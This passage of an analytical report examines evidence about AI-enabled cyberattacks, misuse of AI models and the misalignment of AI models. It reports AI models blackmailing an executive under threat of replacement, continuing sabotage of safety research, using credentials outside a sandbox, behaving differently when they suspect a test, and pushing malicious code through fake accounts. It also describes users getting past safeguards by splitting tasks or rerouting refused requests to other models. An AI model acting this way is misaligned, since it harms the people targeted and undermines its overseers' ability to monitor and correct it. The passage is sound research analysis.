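That range accounts for chance but not for the age of the flaws. Many had been public for only a few months, and some that look unused will come under attack later. How much this matters depends on how quickly attacks usually come, and the companies disagree about that. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, only 39% of the exploited flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) puts the share at 85% for the 332 exploited flaws it tracked. CrowdSec sends detection rules for new flaws to its users' servers, so it may be better at catching early attacks, while VulnCheck also picks up late reports about old flaws.

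Suppose the AI-found flaws had been public for a month on average. If the 14 exploited so far are 85% of those that will eventually be exploited, the final rate will be about 1.6%. If they are 39%, it will be about 3.4%. Both estimates are rough, but 1.3% is probably closer to a minimum than to the final rate.

Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because 1.3% of them have been exploited, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws that had been public for years, and most AI-found flaws have not been public that long. By the end of June 2026, attackers had probably exploited between 0.6% and 1% of all CVEs published that year. If most of the AI-found flaws are equally new, attackers may have exploited them somewhat more often than others of the same age, but with only 14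 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its AI models to find software flaws and reports them so they can be fixed. When it announced the project in April 2026, it warned that attackers could use the same ability to hijack systems or steal data. In May it said Claude had produced 23,019 findings. By the time of Garrity's report, 126 of these had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of the 126.

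One in 126 is 0.8%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 4.4%, so the project's flaws could be exploited much less or much more often than average. Dividing by 23,019 instead gives a tiny rate that means little, because attackers can't use an undisclosed flaw unless they discover it themselves. Garrity suggests that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far, and complains that Anthropic has not updated its public record of findings even though more than 150 had passed their disclosure deadline. The complaint is fair, but a successful repair programme would also keep exploitation low, and a low rate does not show what would happen if attackers had equally good models and found the flaws first.

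### Google's more worrying figures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, presents AI as a cause of the rise in both disclosures and exploitation. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. The monthly average rose roughly 70%, from 10.5 to about 18, although a subheading in Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the increase at almost 100%. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

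Google's and VulnCheck's data differ most on growth. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws in half a year, only about 12% more than its half-year average for 2025. Google's data run two months longer, and Mascellino (2026) notes in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that zero-days jumped to 22 in August, twice the monthly average for the year. But the extra months are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Google follows a much smaller set of cases, and a third of VulnCheck's list for the half-year concerned software for managing websites. Perhaps serious attacks are growing faster than minor ones. Google may also have become better at spotting serious attacks.

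Google's figures show no rise in the share of disclosed vulnerabilities that are exploited. The 127 exploited vulnerabilities it counted in 2025 were 0.26% of that year's CVEs, and the rate for 2026 is 0.23%.

Google's and VulnCheck's findings about flaws found with AI also seem to conflict, but they may both be right, because Google's analysts judge what an attacker could do with a flaw, while VulnCheck's 1.3% concerns what attackers did. Google's analysts say half of the flaws found with AI would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. They rate 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the others, and far fewer as low risk. Only about 3% of each group is rated above medium, so the difference is mostly between low and medium. Google adds that researchers tend to use AI on important systems, which by itself would produce more serious findings.

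Google's best example of exploitation is a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Google treats such cases as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers took three days on average to exploit high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to newer figures from the security company Rapid7. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the same research. These figures only describe flaws that attackers exploited. They are a good reason to patch those flaws quickly, but they don't show that attackers are exploiting a larger share of all flaws.

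### The work-averse attacker

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that criminals who attack large numbers of machines do not exploit every flaw they can, although security models usually assume that an attacker who can exploit a flaw "will eventually do it". Writing a reliable exploit takes skill and time, while reusing one takes little effort, so a criminal with a working exploit has no reason to build another until the first stops making money.

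In their model, the number of machines an exploit can still reach after time *t* is:

machines reached = *N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

*N* is the number of possible targets, *θ* is the share with the flaw, and *λ* is the rate at which owners install the patch. If there are a million targets and 40% have the flaw, the exploit can reach 400,000 machines at first. If owners patch 90% of those within six months, it can then reach 40,000.

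If the same version of the program has a second flaw, it is on the same 400,000 machines, so an exploit for it would take a lot of work to write and bring in no new victims. A flaw in a newer version is worth more because it is on machines the criminal has lost or never reached. Allodi and colleagues therefore predict that mass attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. They report that two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec support all three predictions. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of more than a million machines, found that attackers typically used an exploit for two years before replacing it.

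This explanation fits the flat number of early attacks in VulnCheck's data, since a criminal who needs one way into a company gains little from having fifty. It also agrees with Florêncio and Herley's work on why most internet users escape harm. In both accounts, criminals ignore unprofitable victims and methods.

The model leaves out spies and other skilled groups that choose a particular target and will build whatever they need to reach it. Allodi and colleagues say that such groups account for a small share of attacks, but they may cause a large share of the most serious ones. The model's data also come from a time when people wrote exploits by hand. Google's analysts think attackers may now be using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into exploits. If so, the work that holds attackers back is shrinking, and they should change exploits more often. They would still gain nothing from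 a second way into machines they already control, so making exploits easier to write would not necessarily lead them to use most flaws.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

Every rate above depends on someone noticing the attack and connecting it to a particular flaw. Jacobs and colleagues point out that security software often detects common attacks on websites with one rule for a class of flaws. The software may stop an attack without recording which flaw the attacker tried, so the flaw appears unused. Spies who use a flaw against a few targets may escape notice. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its figures might not include all exploitation and could change as investigators discovered past incidents.

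The lists also grow when more people look for exploitation. VulnCheck runs vulnerable computers as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 of the 495 newly listed flaws on them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. VulnCheck also recorded noticeably more exploited flaws among those published from 2024 onwards, about when three WordPress security companies began issuing many more CVE numbers. Some of that rise came from better record-keeping.

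The catalogue of flaws is also incomplete, which makes the exploitation rate look too high. In October 2026, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 CVE numbers that were already public but had no entry in the official list. Cloud companies often repair flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE number, and Google says this leads public data to undercount AI-found flaws in particular.

Missed attacks probably matter more than missing flaws, but they would have to be extremely common to overturn the main result. If investigators missed half of all exploited flaws, VulnCheck's 1.4% would become 2.8%. Attackers could have used half of all flaws only if investigators missed about 97% of the exploited ones. A miss rate that high is hard to believe for mass attacks, which reach thousands of monitored machines, but it could be true for the flaws that intelligence services use.

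### Great damage from a few flaws

The harm can still be substantial when only a small share of flaws is exploited, because attacks are concentrated on a few of them. Allodi cites research in which the most attacked 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of the attacks for most types of software. In another study, of 20 zero-days, two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen each.

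In 2017, two outbreaks of malicious software, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw in Windows. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals, and the US government put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Microsoft had released a patch in March, two months before WannaCry. The flaw was one of more than ten thousand disclosed that year, so counting it barely changes the share of flaws that were exploited but greatly increases the total damage.

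Total harm also depends on how many flaws there are. If attackers exploit 1% of new flaws, they exploit 480 in a year with 48,000 new flaws and 960 in a year with 96,000. If the number of new flaws doubled from 48,000 to 96,000 and the rate fell by a third, the number exploited would still rise from 480 to 640.

If an organisation has 1,000 unpatched flaws in its software, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being exploited somewhere in the world within a year, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere is over 99%. They may never target that organisation, but if they do, they need only one flaw that still works.

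## What AI companies and governments have seen people do with AI

Some criminals and spies now use AI models to exploit software flaws. The companies that run those models can see some of what these users ask for and how the models answer, but they rarely learn what the users do next. Police and intelligence agencies are better placed to find out, but they publish much less.

### Hackers, fraudsters and weapons engineers

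In September 2026 Anthropic described misuse of its Claude models that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covered only activity it had detected on its own service. It chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and did not say how many malicious users it had found in total. The cases therefore show what some people do with AI, but not how often people do it.

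The hacking cases leave little doubt about intent. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until it went undetected. In another case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and stealing data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects these criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

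A Chinese app studio used Claude for fraud on a larger scale. It ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas posing as people. In two weeks in April, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid people to make the video calls that Claude could not. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, so nobody could have recognised the fraud from a single conversation.

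Anthropic also found six cases of work related to conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, because the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. Safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across many sessions. In another case, a team of Russian freelancers developed software for attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team had done only ordinary freelance work.

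In most of these cases the intent came before the AI. Anthropic says that criminals already scoured the internet for ways into other people's networks, and that the weapons engineers had the hardware and knew how to use it. AI reduced the labour involved. The investigators believe some of the hacking campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, but they had no similar group working without AI for comparison.

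Anthropic also has an interest in looking vigilant. WDBO, an American news outlet, noted that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that it published the findings two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. Still, some of what Anthropic disclosed is unflattering, including that one operator it had banned regained access within days.

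OpenAI's reports have been less alarming. In 2024 its researchers wrote that covert operations using its tools showed "evolution, not revolution", according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The groups mainly wanted to improve their content and work more efficiently. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that they were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. The two companies may attract different users, but timing probably explains more of the difference between their reports, since models became much better at working on their own between 2024 and 2026.

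### An exploit that criminals did not get to use

In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The exploit got past the second login check in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google found the flaw and told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

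Google wrote that its discovery of the criminals' exploit "may have prevented its use", as quoted in ChatAI's *Google Thwarts AI-Powered Hacking Operation Targeting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). Google was right to say "may", because the criminals had also made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit. The exploit went unused either because Google's discovery stopped them or because it did not work well enough, and neither explanation suggests that they were unwilling to use it.

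Google did not think the criminals behind the exploit campaign had used its own Gemini model, and nobody publicly identified the model they used, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). The company that ran the model may never have noticed the misuse. Google found this case by monitoring attackers, while Anthropic finds its cases by monitoring accounts. Either method can miss cases that the other would find.

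### Five biological cases

Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its service for biological weapons. Anthropic described five cases, withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said the people involved were working scientists. It did not claim that any of them meant harm.

| Work | Reason for concern | Innocent explanation | What the safeguards did |
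|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | A military institute was to do the work | Vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | The virus could become more dangerous to people | Early warning of natural strains | Confined the user to weaker models |
| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | The knowledge could also help to strengthen a virus | The plan was to weaken the virus | Let Claude draft it, in about an hour |
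| Catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | Some of the toxins cause paralysis | Painkillers and other medicines | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesign of toxins for a national programme | The user told Claude to keep progress reports vague | Medical research | Mostly did not intervene |

All five users had hidden their location or gone through a reseller. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so even an honest cancer researcher there would have had to do the same to use it.

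Behaviour can be suspicious and still probably innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of the biologists who reach Claude from a blocked country works for a weapons programme. All of them have to disguise their location, so learning that one has done so leaves the chance at 1%. If people in weapons programmes are five times as likely as other biologists to ask for vague progress reports, the chance rises to about 5% for a biologist who makes that request. A biologist might also be vague to protect unpublished results or to obey an employer's secrecy rules.

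The platform behind the virus application served dozens of researchers, many of them virologists. Its developer disguised a location and also built a route that took requests Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models made by other companies. This is good evidence that the developer wanted to get around the safeguards, but weaker evidence about the virologists, who may simply have been tired of refusals.

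Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme, in which thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An investigator who knew exactly what one of them intended would have found no wish to hurt anyone, because it was the officials running the programme who intended harm.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. They no doubt do, but investigators have to apply this idea carefully. If they treat a suspicious request as evidence of a weapons programme and an innocent one as evidence of a well-hidden weapons programme, no request can count in the user's favour. American analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq in 2002.

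Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases without having to settle the question of intent, because the users had accessed Claude from places where it does not offer the service. For the most advanced biological help, it now favours checking who users are and where they work, because it often can't tell their intent from their requests.

It also found about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. Most were ordinary civilian science, which puts the five cases in proportion. Those cases involve trained people, some with state funding and access to laboratories. They provide some evidence about how governments might use AI in weapons research, but very little about the novices in many AI threat models.

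### Eleven months without filters

For eleven months, Anthropic's biological classifiers accidentally did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. This came close to a test of what people do when a safeguard disappears. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

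Outside companies had hired the contractors, and many of those companies vetted them too loosely to have stopped even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

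How reassuring this is depends on how rare the motive is. Suppose a certain share of people would seek help with a biological weapon if they had this access, and the search would catch every attempt.

| Share who would try | Expected number among 50,000 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95% |

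The result is good evidence against a share of 1 in 1,000, and fairly good evidence against 1 in 10,000. But if Bostrom is right that about one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, Anthropic would most likely have found nobody in a group this small, so the result can't be used to distinguish his figure from zero.

The search may also have missed some attempts. Staff read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and The Next Web mentions no check of a random sample of the rest, which would have helped to show how many attempts Sonnet 5 overlooked. If the search caught only half of all attempts, the chance of finding none at a share of 1 in 10,000 would be 8% instead of 0.7%. Someone who split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, as the group in Yemen did, would have been especially hard to catch.

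The deliberate exercises are another weakness. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired to do this kind of testing, and the job would have been good cover because testers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, there would have been a 5% chance that the sample contained no real attempts even if about 35 of the 378 were real.

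The contractors also had reasons not to misuse Claude. They were at work, their employers knew who they were, and they could reasonably expect someone to read what they wrote. A person planning mass murder would probably prefer a private account. Probably no one told the contractors that the filters were off, since Anthropic itself had overlooked the gap, and a contractor who assumed that Claude would refuse had little reason to try. Most of the conversations were also short, while Anthropic expects a real attempt to take months and dozens of questions.

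In a smaller incident, a few contractors did break the rules, exploiting a flaw to get direct access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be pursuing biological weapons, and would worry far more that someone was copying the model's abilities into another model. People willing to misuse a powerful model do not necessarily want to use it for mass murder.

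Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. That seems right, but mainly because would-be biological attackers are rare in any group of 50,000 people, which was true before the filters failed.

### What MI5 has said

Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and seized computers, so they are more likely than an AI company to learn what a suspect wants. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in his annual speech that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that he also said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. That year MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the government's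 AI Security Institute.

On terrorism in general, McCallum spoke of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies", as quoted in Adler (2026), *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*. A summary of Khanna (2026), *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, describes terrorists as "already exploiting" AI for attack capabilities. This is a stronger claim, because someone who seeks to exploit a tool may get nothing useful from it.

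A year earlier, McCallum had said that some would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and studying targets (Paton Walsh, 2025, *'A new era'*). He named no cases, so outsiders can't tell how many people he meant or whether the "weapons research" went beyond bombs. MI5 has good reasons for secrecy, but its statements are evidence only that such intent exists, not of how common it is. Its officers could also miss someone who confides only in a chatbot.

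### Attackers who asked a chatbot

Police have confirmed a few cases in which people consulted chatbots before violent attacks. On 1 January 2025, an American special forces soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related matters. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet and warnings against illegal acts. That May, a man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four others. According to a federal criminal complaint against an alleged supplier, he had looked up information on explosives in an AI chat application.

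Neither case shows that AI made the attack possible. The soldier had military training, and bombers found instructions in books and on websites long before chatbots existed. To measure how much AI helped, investigators would have to know what each man would have done without it. Their choice of weapon is more informative, because both men were willing to cause violence, had access to a chatbot, and asked about explosives.

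These cases are known because police searched the attackers' records after the attacks. Nobody has a comparable count of people who asked similar questions and then did nothing, but there are probably far more of them.

A shooting in Canada shows how hard it can be to predict whether a user will become violent. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show a credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had to judge intent from conversations alone, and it would have faced the same decision about many users who never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would have alerted police to the shooter, but it would also have sent officers to the homes of many harmless people.

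### Why fraud and hacking came first

Fraud and hacking were large businesses before chatbots existed. A thief who starts using AI already has a motive, plenty of victims and a way to get paid, and can find out within hours whether a new method works. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has hardly any of these advantages. Such attackers were already very rare in START's records, so there were few of them for AI to help.

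The same record means that a few years without an attack are weak evidence about whether AI has made attacks more likely. Suppose such attacks happened once every 30 years on average, and AI tripled the rate to once every ten years. The chance of two years without an attack would still be about 82%, down from about 94%.

Safeguards explain only some of what Anthropic saw. They kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models, which gave mostly clerical help. But hackers and weapons engineers faced safeguards too, and many got what they wanted. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker, who did better by breaking the work into innocent-looking pieces. Filters for known biological weapons are stricter, so they may work better. Even so, the virus platform's developer found other models to send the refused requests to.

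Difficulty probably matters as well. EconoTimes reports that in December 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models beat its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish. Models have improved since, and Brent and McKelvey doubt that tacit knowledge is a major barrier. But the failed rocket in Yemen shows that people with hardware, experience and an AI model can still get the physical part wrong.

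Poor detection could hide many attempts. Some of the users in Anthropic's biological cases went through services that kept no record of their conversations, and no company can see what someone does with a freely available model on a home computer. But thousands of deaths would be hard to miss, so the lack of mass-casualty attacks is much firmer evidence than the lack of reported plots.

The remaining explanation is that few people want to carry out such attacks. According to thezvi, very few want to even in theory, the barriers are high, and people mostly don't do things. He expects no attack until well after AI has made one possible for some people who would carry it out. This is a judgment, but it is consistent with the terrorism record and with the weapons that chatbot users have chosen so far. It also implies that a period without attacks would not prove a model safe.

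In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to quantify threat actors' intent to develop newly designed weapons. According to thezvi, it gave each actor a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It put the chance that a finished weapon would be used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher, which would fit about ten such actors.

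He thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and asks how many actors Anthropic had in mind. The top of Anthropic's range is 400 times the bottom, but the estimate separates wanting a weapon from making one and using it, so critics can say which number they dispute.

Freely available models may eventually help distinguish between the explanations, because users can run them without a company's filters. If filters have been the main barrier to attacks, attempts should become more common as these models catch up with the best commercial ones. If few people want to attack, or the laboratory work is still too hard for them, attempts will increase much less.

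## Tests and incidents showing what AI models do when able to cause harm

In nearly all the misuse described so far, a person wanted something harmful and an AI model helped. Misalignment threat models concern harm that an AI model does without being asked to. An AI model has no grievance or political cause for an analyst to study, so anyone who predicts that it will do harm has to explain why it would. The usual explanation is a general argument about goals, which researchers can now compare with test results and several real incidents.

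### Why almost any goal might lead to power-seeking

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable AI system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, protect its goal from change and gather resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. His example was a chess-playing robot, which can't win games once switched off and would be helped to win by more computing power. Bostrom named this tendency instrumental convergence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he combined it with the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal.

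A small calculation shows why the argument is appealing. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, of which one happens if the system is switched off and three are reachable only if it stays on. If the system's goal ranks the four in a random order, the probability that the top-ranked outcome requires it to stay on is 3/4. If there are 100 outcomes and 99 of them require it to stay on, the probability is 99%. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

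Those results average over all possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. They train a model towards behaviour they want, which may produce a model that accepts being switched off or has no stable goal at all. Instrumental convergence explains why a system with certain goals would seek power, but it doesn't show that training produces such goals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the missing steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best people at important tasks. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

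| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
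| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The third and fourth premises cover the step from what AI systems could do to what they will do. Someone who assumed that any system able to seize power would try to would set both to 100%, which would raise the product from 5% to about 20%.

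The argument depends most on the third premise, because Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence to support it. If ordinary training produced safe systems with little extra effort or expense, the fourth premise would lose much of its support too. The third premise would be weaker if models with the means and an unwatched opportunity to take extra access hardly ever did so, even as they became more capable. If models kept taking extra access in new situations after developers had trained the tendency away in tests, that would support the premise.

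### Choosing to do harm or following instructions

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that many early experiments on this question could not distinguish a model's own tendencies from obedience to instructions. They compare research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and such stories convinced many people that apes could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing.

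Summerfield's team thinks some AI researchers do much the same. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that the model can give wrong answers on purpose, but anyone would expect that from a model that follows instructions.

In other studies, a model gets one goal, learns of a conflicting one and sometimes acts on the second. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert, mention that another is better, and see whether it changes its recommendation. If it did, the original result would be weak evidence of a wish for power.

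The critics also object to loose counting. One chess study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. The critics accept the study's main finding about OpenAI's o3, which is that it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

Some researchers object that the ability to scheme is dangerous by itself. The critics reply that people can direct a compliant model, but this holds only as long as the model stays compliant in situations nobody has tested. Others object that later models may develop a tendency to scheme. The critics answer that nobody knows how ability and tendency change as models grow, so researchers should measure both. They also reject accepting weaker evidence because the stakes are high.

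The 2025 critique concedes that the comparison with apes has a flaw, because chimps did not become much more capable every few months. Some later experiments have better controls, and AISI's own tests have since produced more worrying evidence.

### Experiments that measure propensity

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several companies by giving them control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

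The researchers acknowledged that they had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The 96% rate therefore applies to a situation built to produce blackmail, and it is weak evidence about ordinary office work. It shows, however, that the safety training of the time had not ruled such behaviour out.

In PropensityBench, described earlier, Sehwag and colleagues found that models used the harmful tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with pressure, such as a tighter deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace the model. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 10.5% for o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both were among the most capable models of their time. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, the average rose to about 64%, so some of the models' restraint seems to have been a reaction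 to alarming tool names. A model's propensity to cause harm varies with the conditions, and a tester can't measure it once and apply the result everywhere.

UK AISI later tested models for sabotage of AI safety research and found none that started it unprompted. When the testers placed models in the middle of ongoing sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

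Anthropic reported a much larger difference between models in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can run programs, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

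The rate fell by a factor of more than twelve from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 is the more capable model. An analyst who inferred intent from capability would have expected the rate to rise. Propensity can fall while ability grows, and a capability test alone would not have shown the change. The fall is also some evidence against Carlsmith's third premise, because Anthropic produced a model that was both better behaved and more useful.

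A lower breach rate can still lead to as many incidents, or more, if the number of opportunities grows. A thousand opportunities at 39% would lead to 390 breaches, as would about 12,600 opportunities at 3.1%, and a large company could easily run that many agents. Mythos 5.2 also still has the ability to commit these breaches, so the danger could return if someone retrained it or if it met a situation unlike the tests.

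### When a model suspects a test

The main reason to doubt the 3.1% is that Mythos 5.2 may have recognised many of the scenarios as tests. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

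A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and had a judge model score whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the score indicating that it had, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. He complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

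The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a model suspects a test in a share *s* of scenarios, misbehaves at rate *a* when it does and at rate *b* when it doesn't, then:

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test (*a* = 0), the measured rate of 3.1% would imply the following rates of misbehaviour when it did not suspect one.

| Share of scenarios in which it suspected a test | Rate when it did not |
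|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

Most of the improvement over Mythos 5 remains under the 43% figure, but all of it could disappear under the 96% figure. Neither figure comes from the sandbox test itself, and it is extreme to assume that suspicion always prevents misbehaviour. The 43% figure seems the better guide because it at least concerns suspicion that affected a choice.

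Models can behave better or worse when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Mythos 5 did something closer to the opposite in July 2026, when AISI gave it a hacking exercise on a simulated network.

In 9 of 43 runs during cyber testing by the UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve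 malicious code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model reasons that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that too readily concludes its victims are imaginary is dangerous however it would otherwise behave.

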